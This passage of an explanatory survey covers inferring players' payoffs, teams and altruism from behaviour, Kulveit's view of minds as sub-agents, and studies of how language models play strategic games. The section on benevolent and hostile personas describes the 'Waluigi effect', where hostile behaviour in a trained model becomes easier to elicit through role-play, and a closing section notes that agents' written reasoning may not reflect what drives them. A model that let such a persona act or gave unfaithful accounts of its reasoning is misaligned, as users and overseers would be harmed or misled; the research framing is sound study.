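where x_i is player i's vote, w_ij is player j's influence on i, and b_i is a threshold. Player i votes yes if the weighted sum of the others' votes is above the threshold and no if it is below. A negative weight means that i prefers to vote against j.

If all weights and thresholds are zero, every combination of votes is an equilibrium, so the usual empty answer fits any record. Honorio and Ortiz exclude it through the likelihood. They assume that the votes are an equilibrium with probability q, and that all equilibria are equally likely. Otherwise the votes are some other combination, again chosen at random. If n players have E equilibria, the probability of a particular combination is

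q/E if it is an equilibrium, and (1 − q)/(2^n − E) if it isn't.

A game therefore fits well if its equilibria include most of the observed votes and few other outcomes. Suppose three senators vote unanimously on nine bills out of ten. With the best value of q, a game whose only equilibria are the two unanimous outcomes makes this record about 13,500 times as probable as the game with zero weights. But treating all equilibria as equally likely is a selection rule, and the bounds for entry games were designed to avoid such rules.

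Counting the equilibria is intractable when there are many players. Honorio and Ortiz show that, under certain assumptions about the weights, the equilibria are usually a tiny fraction of all outcomes. They therefore leave out the count and look for weights that maximize the number of observed votes that are equilibria. One of their methods predicts each senator's vote from all the others' by logistic regression and uses the coefficients as influence weights. A penalty on the size of the weights keeps most of them at zero.

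Honorio and Ortiz applied their method to three sessions of the US Senate between 1995 and 2009, with 613, 380 and 215 votes. In samples of 20 senators, it fitted new votes better than the Ising model, a standard statistical model of correlated choices. In a graph of all 100 senators from 2007 to 2009, most influence was between members of the same party, and the Republicans were more tightly connected than the Democrats. Barack Obama directly influenced only one colleague, and Honorio and Ortiz suggest this was because senators running for president were too busy campaigning. *From Behavior to Sparse Graphical Games* (2016) cites their finding that Obama's influence on Republicans grew in the last sessions before his candidacy while John McCain's shrank.

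Such stories are hard to check. Two senators who ignore each other but both represent farming states will often vote alike, and the regression may link them. Even perfect knowledge of the equilibria wouldn't determine the graph. Honorio and Ortiz give three games for three players in which the thresholds are zero and only unanimous votes are equilibria:

- Player 2 follows player 1, and player 3 follows player 2.
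- Players 2 and 3 both follow player 1.
- Each player follows the other two.

Suppose a lobbyist pays player 2 to oppose a bill that player 1 supports. Player 3 will vote no in the first game but yes in the second.

Honorio and Ortiz aim to recover the equilibria. They don't claim to have found the true influences, which they write would take controlled experiments to check. They prefer graphs with few links mainly because these are easier to interpret. Recovering the equilibria takes little data. *Learning Graphical Games from Behavioral Data* (2017) shows that if at most k others influence each of n players, a number of observations proportional to k²·log n is enough. For the same k, going from 100 players to 200 raises this number by only about 15%.

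### Inferring teams from movement

People can often tell who is working with whom after seeing a few moves. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) developed an algorithm that does the same, inferring the teams from the players' actions when the payoffs are known. For each possible arrangement of teams, it works out what every player would do. Members of a team act as if a single planner controlled them all to maximise their total reward, while a player without a team best-responds to what they expect the others to do. An arrangement can also combine the two, such as one player responding to a team of two. The algorithm assumes that actions follow the logit formula, and updates the probability of each arrangement by Bayes' rule.

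For example, suppose a step towards a stag is worth 2 more than a step towards a hare if a hunter is in a team, and 1 less if the hunter is alone. If λ is 1, the hunter steps towards the stag with probability 88% when in a team and 27% when alone. An observer who starts at 50% should put the probability of a team at 77% after one such step and 91% after two.

Shum and colleagues tested the algorithm on nine scenes with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare was worth 1 point to whoever caught it. A stag was worth 20 points to share, but at least two hunters had to enter its square at the same moment to catch it. At three points in each scene, 37 people rated whether each pair of hunters was cooperating. Their average ratings were close to the algorithm's probabilities. People and the algorithm often inferred who was cooperating after a single move, and both reversed that inference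 when a hunter who had seemed to be helping with a stag went for a hare instead. People were generally less confident than the algorithm, and in one scene they inferred cooperation sooner. The algorithm also predicted people's guesses about the next move, with a correlation above 0.7, and did better than a model without teams.

This shows that the algorithm's inferences are similar to people's, but not that either are correct. A selfish hunter who expects help should also go for the stag, since half a stag is worth 10 points and a hare only 1. The algorithm can therefore distinguish selfish hunters from team members only by making assumptions about what a selfish hunter expects the others to do. Shum and colleagues note that cooperation in these scenes always meant converging on one place, so simpler rules might have worked. The method also becomes slow with many players and can't easily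 represent dislike or punishment.

### Separating altruism from taste

A player is either in a team or not, but people can care about others to any degree. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that player i maximises

r_i + w_i·(the average of the other players' r),

where r_i is the player's own reward and w_i is their altruism. A selfish player has a w_i of 0, and a spiteful one has a negative w_i. Each player's own reward depends only on the state and on their own action. Altruism of this kind affects behaviour only because a player's actions change the state that the others will face.

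The analyst can separate w_i from r_i more easily after seeing the same player in different groups. Suppose Ann, a cook, decides whether to hand her partner onions. Her total gain from doing so is c + w·g, where c is how much she likes the task and g is what her partner gains. With Bob, g is 2, and Ann's choices imply a total gain of 0.5. She may be selfish and enjoy the task (w = 0, c = 0.5), or be altruistic and dislike it (w = 0.5, c = −0.5). With Carol, g is 6, and Ann's choices imply a total gain of 2.5. If Ann were selfish, her gain would still be 0.5, so only the altruistic explanation fits her choices with both partners.

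In practice, the analyst has to infer g from Bob and Carol's behaviour, so they too need to appear in more than one group. Regrouping also helps with the shifts that hide rewards in Markov games, because a new partner changes how the state responds to Ann's actions, much as a new law of motion would.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if groups have n members, n + 1 players can be enough to infer every w_i exactly and every r_i up to a constant. The proof assumes that the players are at a logit equilibrium with a known λ. Each player must also appear in two groups, and the partners in those groups must make the state change in sufficiently different ways. In the best case, three groups are enough.

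If only Ann changes groups, her own reward can still contain an unknown amount for each state, unless she is selfish. The result also depends on her caring equally about all her partners. Otherwise, both records would fit perfectly if she enjoyed the task (c = 0.5), did not care about Bob, and cared about Carol with a weight of one third. Finally, the players must all have the same λ. If Ann's λ is twice her partners', the analyst will underestimate their rewards relative to hers, and she will appear twice as altruistic as she is.

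So far the only tests have used simulated players. Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their methods on random games with three players and 512 states, scaling the errors so that random guessing would score 1. Spreading the same amount of data over four groups instead of one cut their main method's error in estimating altruism from 0.35 to 0.02. Another of their methods, which assumes exact logit equilibrium, had an error of only 0.06 with one group and 0.04 with four.

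They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly spiteful cooks who worked in pairs, and used the inferred rewards to build artificial partners with any desired level of altruism. With data from all three pairs, these partners helped almost as much as partners built from the true rewards. An earlier method, which used data from only one pair, produced partners that sometimes did more harm when they were meant to be more altruistic.

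### What counts as an agent

Cooks and senators are clearly agents, but other cases are less obvious. A rock of the right size to block a pipe stops the water well without trying to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. The paper contrasts this with a 2018 proposal by Orseau and colleagues, which counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of an objective. That proposal considers only what the system actually does, so it might count the rock as an agent.

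Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time and on the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. An experimenter can change either number:

| | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | If it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 70% | 30% |
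| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 30% | 70% |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants cheese goes right in the original set-up and left after either change. A clockwork mouse that always turns right behaves like the real one in the original set-up, so no amount of watching them there would reveal the difference. The experimenter has to change the set-up and let the mouse learn about the change, because if the cheese moved just once, without warning, even the real mouse would go right.

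Two more interventions show what the mouse cares about. The experimenter can hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops reacting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. The experimenter can also make the mouse's position independent of its choice. If the mouse then stops reacting to where the cheese is, it was choosing for the sake of the consequences. A weathercock turns with the wind whether or not its turning has any effect.

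Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that labels variables as decisions or goals and groups the connected ones into agents, so the analyst doesn't have to say in advance how many players there are. They prove that the algorithm is correct under five assumptions, some of them strong. One is that agents respond optimally to every intervention, so a person who sticks to old habits could fail the test. Another is that only decisions react to changes for the sake of their consequences, which comes close to assuming that the definition is right. In general, the algorithm can find agents where there are none.

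The analyst also has to choose the variables and be able to set each of them, which is feasible in a computer simulation but not in the Senate. The result is only a graph of decisions and goals. The graph would be the same for a mouse that sought cheese and a mouse that avoided it, although the direction in which each mouse ran would show the difference.

The algorithm can also group decisions wrongly. If one person makes two sets of decisions for unrelated goals, it counts two agents. Kenton and colleagues accept this because no experiment could show whether one agent or two had made those decisions. If two people's decisions serve a shared goal, the algorithm would count them as one agent.

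Under this definition, whether something counts as an agent also depends on what the analyst includes in the system. If a heater started cooling the room instead of warming it, its thermostat would behave the same way, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a program that learns by trial and error is an agent while it is training, but generally not once its policy is fixed. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. But two analysts could run the same experiments on the same thermostat and disagree about whether it is an agent, because only one waited for a new model to come out.

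## Minds and AI systems built from sub-agents (from 2018)

Drawing the boundary of an agent is even harder when the possible players are parts of one mind. In 2018 Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggested that a person's decisions are the outcome of many interacting parts, or sub-agents, each with its own aims. On this view, anyone who wants an AI system to learn a person's values has to solve an inverse game, inferring each part's aims from what the person does.

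### A mind as a game between its parts

Kulveit started from predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and corrects itself when it is wrong. In an extension called active inference, the brain can also reduce the error by acting to make the world match the prediction. Kulveit guessed that many subsystems in the brain work this way, each tracking a variable, "predicting" a desirable level of it, and creating a need for action when the actual level differs. The variable may be as simple as hunger or as complicated as social status.

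He thought a utility function might describe one of these subsystems fairly well, but not the whole person. In his example, two parts of a person play a prisoner's dilemma every day, and an outsider sees only the joint outcome. On Monday both cooperate, on Tuesday one exploits the other, and for the rest of the week both defect. Treated as a single agent, the person has the same four options every day but picks different ones on different days. The person even picks mutual defection, which both parts like less than mutual cooperation. In general, no well-behaved preferences over the four outcomes would produce such a sequence.

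A utility function that can depend on the date and the whole history still fits any sequence, because it can give the highest value to whatever happened. But such a function doesn't help predict what the person will want in new circumstances.

Kulveit expected people to look most like utility maximisers when one part is in control or when the parts manage to bargain or trade, though their compromise may not last. He expected people to look least like utility maximisers when the parts are stuck in an equilibrium that suits none of them. He pointed out that people are fairly consistent when they exchange stocks for money, but may trade money, free time and friendship at very different rates in different situations. That fits his model, but it would also fit a single agent who finds unfamiliar comparisons difficult.

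Kulveit called the model a best guess and was 80% confident in the idea that the mind is made of many agents. He was unsure how complex the parts should be. Psychologists often describe them as almost complete people, which he thought was too complex. In Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, they are often as simple as logic gates. When a commenter asked whether anyone had made the model quantitative, Kulveit replied that fitting the whole model to people didn't seem feasible yet.

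### Four meanings of alignment

Aligning an AI system with a person means, roughly, getting it to act on what the person wants. If the person consists of several parts, Kulveit saw at least four things this could mean:

- The system does what the person would approve of, without asking. Only the result of the internal contest then counts, and the losing parts have no say.
- The system also asks the person questions. Different questions can bring out different parts, so a system that chooses the questions has a lot of power over the answers.
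- The system models the whole person, including the way the parts settle their disagreements.
- The system tries to do what the person wants it to do, and has to work out for itself what that is. It may settle on the wishes of one part, and there may be no unique answer.

The first two can amount to the same thing if the system's actions influence what the person approves of.

The third meaning seems the most faithful to the person, but Kulveit worried about what would happen to such a model as it became more powerful. With more computation, some parts might grow faster than others. Even if they all grew at the same rate, the game between them might reach a different equilibrium. And if something pushed the system to become more consistent, one part might take control and eliminate the rest. In inverse game theory, these are counterfactuals, and an analyst couldn't predict them from only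 the compromises the parts had reached so far.

Kulveit also suspected that many proposals would reach only the part of the mind that talks. That part deals largely with social rules and with justifying what the person has already done, so the values it reports may be mostly those of the surrounding society. If much of what people want comes from imagining what others want, it may be easier to learn the values of five close friends together than those of any one of them.

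### The case for many agents

A commenter replied that it would help to see a mind as a collection of agents, each with its own utility function. The commenter thought that aligning a system with many agents isn't too hard if there is a reasonable way to divide utility fairly among them. The commenter also doubted that predictive processing made values harder to infer. Some models of limited rationality make values easier to infer because they assume, as the logit formula does, that people choose better actions more often.

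Fair division is a demanding condition, though, because play doesn't reveal how strongly each part cares, so the analyst can't just add up the inferred payoffs. A common alternative is to maximise the product of the parts' gains over what each would get if they failed to agree. Rescaling one part's payoffs doesn't change which outcome is best by this measure. But the gains depend on how the parts affect one another, including the nonstrategic component, which equilibrium play doesn't reveal. Someone studying a household has more evidence to work with, since they may see purchases that only one member uses.

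Kulveit later described what was missing as a theory of hierarchical agency, which would explain how an agent relates to the agents it consists of. Game theory, by contrast, describes how agents on the same level interact.

### Agents as probability distributions

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) offer a mathematical theory of this relationship in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, an idea from active inference, where an agent predicts the outcomes it wants to bring about. If agent i gives outcome o the probability P_i(o), its utility from that outcome is log P_i(o). They chose the logarithm because language models are trained to give high log-probability to the text in their training data.

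An agent with these utilities that followed the logit formula with λ = 1 would produce each outcome o with probability P_i(o). So the theory fixes the scale of the payoffs by definition, although behaviour alone can't reveal it.

Several agents combine into one by a weighted geometric mean,

P(o) = (1/Z)·P_1(o)^β_1·P_2(o)^β_2·…,

where the weights β_i sum to one and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. In logarithms, this is just a weighted sum of the parts' utilities. It applies naturally to language models, most of which end by turning a list of scores into probabilities with the logit formula. If the scores are the sum of several lists, the output is a combination of this kind.

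The combined agent has a single utility function, like an efficient household with fixed bargaining weights. Of the minds Kulveit considered, the theory therefore covers only those whose parts have reached a compromise, not those whose parts keep defecting against each other.

### When every part gains

Lee and colleagues ask when the parts would be better off together than alone. Agent i's gain from joining is

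Δ_i = Σ P(o)·log P_i(o) − Σ P_i(o)·log P_i(o),

where both sums run over all outcomes. The first sum is the agent's average utility from what the combined agent does, and the second is its average utility from what it would do alone. Joining can help because an agent on its own doesn't always produce its favourite outcome.

For example, suppose two agents have the following probabilities, and combine with equal weights:

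| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Second agent | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Combined | 0.908 | 0.046 | 0.046 |

The agents agree about the best outcome and disagree about the other two. Combining them makes the best outcome slightly more likely, and each agent gains about 0.006. An ordinary average would have left the probability of the best outcome at 0.9 and the others at 0.05 each, and both agents would have lost. Lee and colleagues prove that an ordinary average can never make some agents better off without making others worse off. Averaging is equivalent to picking one agent at random and letting it decide alone.

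With only two outcomes, the geometric mean can't make both agents gain either. If they have different favourites, both lose. If they have the same favourite, its combined probability lies between the two original ones, so the agent that favoured it more strongly loses. With three or more outcomes, there are groups of every size in which all the agents can gain, but in some groups no choice of weights achieves this. For example, if one agent assigns the outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another assigns 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, both gain only if outcomes 1 and 2 each have a combined probability above 0.8, which is impossible.

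An agent can also benefit without every part inside it benefiting. Someone may benefit from joining a hard-working team even though the part of them that wants to sleep doesn't. Lee and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the parts combine exactly into the agent that benefits. An adviser who made sure that every person in a group benefited could still make some of their sub-agents worse off.

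### One output, many possible parts

Suppose an AI assistant answers a certain request with probability 0.5, asks a question with probability 0.3 and refuses with probability 0.2. What parts does it consist of? Here are two possibilities, each with two equally weighted parts:

| | Answer | Ask | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| First possibility, part A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
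| First possibility, part B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Second possibility, part A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Second possibility, part B | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

As a check on the first, the square root of 0.6 × 0.39 is 0.484. The same calculation gives 0.290 for asking and 0.195 for refusing. Dividing these three numbers by their sum gives the output, apart from rounding.

The two possibilities produce the same output. In the first, neither part strongly prefers to refuse. In the second, one part would refuse most of the time, but another part that strongly prefers to answer holds it back.

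More examples are easy to construct. An analyst can choose any distribution for part A, then get part B by squaring each of the whole agent's output probabilities, dividing by part A's probability for the same output, and rescaling the results to sum to one. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can be split in this way into any number of parts, all different from one another and from the whole. The analyst can also fix some of the parts in advance and find others that complete the output. So whatever hostile part someone suspects a model contains, some set of parts includes it and fits the model's output exactly.

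The choice matters for Kulveit's worry about growing systems. The two assistants are indistinguishable while part A's weight is a half. If that weight rises to three quarters, the assistant in the first possibility still refuses about 20% of the time, while the one in the second refuses nearly 40%.

Accepting only parts that all gain from combining would narrow the possibilities, but it wouldn't leave a single answer. It would exclude both possibilities in the table, where every part loses. But in the earlier example, one agent with probabilities 0.906, 0.056 and 0.038 and another with 0.906, 0.038 and 0.056 produce the same combined output and also both gain. The criterion also assumes that parts exist only where they benefit, which needn't be true of a mind that has never been free to split up.

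The number of parts also complicates fair division. Lee and colleagues show that replacing a part with several smaller ones leaves the output unchanged if the smaller ones share its weight. But if a fair rule gave every part an equal vote, an analyst who split one part in two would double its influence. Someone therefore has to decide how many parts there are before dividing anything fairly, and they can't infer that number from the output.

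More varied circumstances could help, as with games that unfold over time. Observing the assistant's output under different instructions would rule out some sets of parts, provided the instructions change only the weights and not the parts themselves.

### Benevolent and hostile personas

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the "Waluigi effect", named after the sinister counterpart of the friendly video-game character Luigi. Users have reported that after developers train a language model to be helpful, for example, hostile behaviour can become easier to elicit, often through role-play.

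In the theory, a persona is one of the parts. Suppose training raises the weight of a benevolent persona but keeps the output almost the same, as developers often try to do so that the model doesn't lose other abilities. For small changes, the weights must then satisfy

Σ_i (change in β_i)·c_i ≈ 0,

where c_i is the covariance, under the current output, between persona i's utilities and the benevolent persona's. It is positive for personas that mostly agree with the benevolent one and negative for those that oppose it. The benevolent persona's own term is positive, so something else has to cancel it.

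A model might have a benevolent persona, a hostile one with exactly the opposite preferences, and a neutral one that is indifferent between all outcomes. If the benevolent persona's weight rises by 0.1, the hostile persona's must also rise by 0.1, and the neutral persona's must fall by 0.2. If there were a second benevolent persona with the same preferences as the first, its weight could fall by 0.1 instead, and the hostile persona's weight wouldn't have to change.

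So the hostile persona doesn't always have to gain weight. Lee and colleagues state that it must gain weight if it is the only persona opposed to the benevolent one and no other persona loses weight. But the weights sum to one, so the benevolent persona's extra weight would then have to come from the hostile one, and the output couldn't stay the same. Their more general inequality avoids this problem by allowing for aligned personas that lose weight. Even where the hostile persona gains weight, the output is by assumption almost unchanged, so the model isn't yet behaving worse, but there is a danger that a later prompt might shift the balance.

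A second theorem shows that, for a given small change in the output, deliberately bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of harmful outcomes more than only strengthening the benevolent one does. Roughly, the developer gains an extra direction in which to push. The theorem compares only the final results and doesn't count any harm the hostile persona might do in the meantime.

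These results are theorems about probability distributions, not experimental findings about language models. Lee and colleagues describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline and say the parts needn't correspond to any persona or circuit that researchers could find inside a trained network. An experiment would have to identify the personas by an independent method, then check whether their weights change as predicted.

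### Whether language models play as the methods assume

Separate AI agents are easier to study than the parts of a mind because the analyst can see what each agent does. Most methods for inferring payoffs assume that players form reasonable beliefs about each other and act on them, with mistakes of a known kind. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested both steps in three open-weight language models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

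The models played three games. The first was a repeated game with two actions per player, against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. The second was a simplified three-player poker game with a 20-card deck. The third was The Chameleon, where players give one-word clues to a secret word and try to identify the one player who doesn't know it.

Sobotka and colleagues measured what a model had worked out about its opponents in two ways. They trained a "probe", a simple linear formula that predicts a hidden fact, such as an opponent's card, from the numbers inside the network, and they call its prediction an internal belief. They also asked the model directly. The internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which they had to use a cruder probe.

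The models' beliefs became less accurate when the task required several steps. The task was to identify which of two types of opponent a model faced. When the types differed only in how often they chose each action, the probes for the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. This fell below 65% when each type also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds. When the models had to work out each type's behaviour from its payoffs, accuracy stayed low or fell further, sometimes almost to chance. The models also became worse at revising their beliefs as a game went on. Sobotka and colleagues found that the correlation between these revisions and those given by Bayes' rule fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action game, and by the third turn of the other two games.

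The link from beliefs to actions was even weaker. In 1,000 two-action games, a best response to its own internal belief would have earned the model more about 95% of the time. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Putting the internal belief into the prompt changed the models' actions but didn't reliably increase their payoffs.

This may not be a failure to act on beliefs. In the two-action game, a formula that used only the record of play predicted the opponent's behaviour almost as well as the probe did, since counting past actions is nearly enough. The result shows that the models had the information they needed to do better, but not that they had drawn the right conclusion from it. Sobotka and colleagues also assume that the models' goal was to earn points, as the prompt instructed. We can't tell from low earnings alone whether a player chose badly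 or wanted something else, which is the old problem of separating a player's values from its way of choosing.

Still, some of the errors look much more like mistakes than aims. The models often chose the best action with a probability above 90% when it was labelled A, but much less reliably when it was labelled B. After Sobotka and colleagues swapped the labels, the models still favoured whichever action was labelled A.

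An analyst who assumed logit mistakes would misread this label bias as a payoff. Suppose a model chooses A 95% of the time when A is worth 1 point more than B, and chooses B 60% of the time when B is worth 1 point more. If the letter A adds a fixed amount to an action's appeal, the logit formula gives a λ of about 1.7 and a value for the letter of about 0.76 points. An analyst who knew λ but saw only the first case would conclude that A was worth 1.76 points more than B. Swapping the labels solves this particular problem, and analysts can do that much more easily with a language model than with a firm such as an airline.

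Better play also didn't always come with more accurate beliefs. In a version of the opponent-type task where the models always saw the payoffs, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time in the hardest condition, although its beliefs about the opponent's type were least accurate there. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have responded directly to the opponent's past actions without working out the type. More recent models may be closer to what the methods assume. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between beliefs and actions largely disappeared with two actions but came back with three.

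### Recognising strategies

Another way to study language-model agents is to infer the rules they follow instead of their payoffs. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, did this for repeated prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds. They looked for four rules:

- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.
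- Win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one.

They trained a classifier on artificial games between players who followed these rules, with random errors in 5% of moves. The best version, a neural network that reads the moves in order, recognised the rule about 94% of the time. They then applied it to games between language models, and kept only the cases where it gave one rule a probability above 90%. Among these, Llama 3.1 405B followed win-stay, lose-shift 46.5% of the time, and GPT-4o 34.1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's most common rule was to always cooperate, at 31.7%. Mistral Large used all four rules, each between 19.7% and 29.9% of the time.

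These shares are less reliable than they look. If both players cooperate throughout, three of the four rules predict the same moves. Huynh and colleagues count every rule that fits, so such a game adds to all three totals. An agent that follows a different rule may also be given one of the four labels. The paper is also inconsistent. According to its conclusion, Llama often defects throughout, but in its results win-stay, lose-shift is the most common rule. The language with the most constant defection is Arabic in one place and English in another.

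A player's rule doesn't identify its payoffs either, since a selfish player who expects retaliation and a player who cares about fairness may both play tit for tat. Huynh and colleagues came closer to studying payoffs by multiplying all the stakes by 0.1, 1 or 10, which doesn't change anyone's best response. GPT-4o became more selfish when the stakes were low, and Mistral Large when they were high. In one Vietnamese condition with low stakes, Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to misread the numbers and try to get the largest penalties instead of the smallest. An analyst who saw only its moves might have inferred that it preferred larger penalties.

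They also ran a game in which three agents decided whether to contribute to a common fund. The agents contributed more when the fund grew by a larger factor, as expected of players who respond to incentives. But their choices also depended heavily on the instructions. Agents instructed to be selfish contributed at most about 2% of the time. With cooperative instructions, contribution rates differed by up to 29 percentage points between English and Vietnamese.

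An analyst who combines records from different prompts can't assume that the payoffs stayed the same, because the player may be the model together with its instructions. To apply the causal test for agents, the analyst would have to decide whether to count the instructions as part of the player.

Using copies of the same model also makes it hard to tell whether agents prefer to coordinate. By the last round of the common-fund game, the three agents mostly made the same choice, and with Mistral Large they almost always did. They may have preferred to match each other, or the copies may just have responded similarly to similar prompts. The method that infers from radio stations' choices whether they want to coordinate assumes that each station's private reasons are independent of the others'. Copies of a model with the same biases violate that assumption, and would appear to be coordinating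 even if each ignored the others.

### Evidence beyond actions

Investigators can often read AI agents' messages and written reasoning as well as watch what the agents do. This text can distinguish between motives that would lead to the same actions, but only if it reflects what drives the agents' choices. The gap between stated and internal beliefs in the game experiments is a reason not to assume that it does.

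Neither Sobotka and colleagues nor Huynh and colleagues estimate the payoffs of language-model agents from their joint play. Methods for this exist, and the agents would suit them in some ways. An experimenter could deduct a known number of points for an action to find the scale of an agent's payoffs, and swap the labels on the actions to remove the effect of any preference for a particular letter. Moving agents between groups, as Villin and Dimitrakakis did with their simulated cooks, could separate altruism from the agents' own tastes. The experimenter could also give the agents known aims in their instructions, hide those aims from the analyst, and check how often the inferred payoffs were right.
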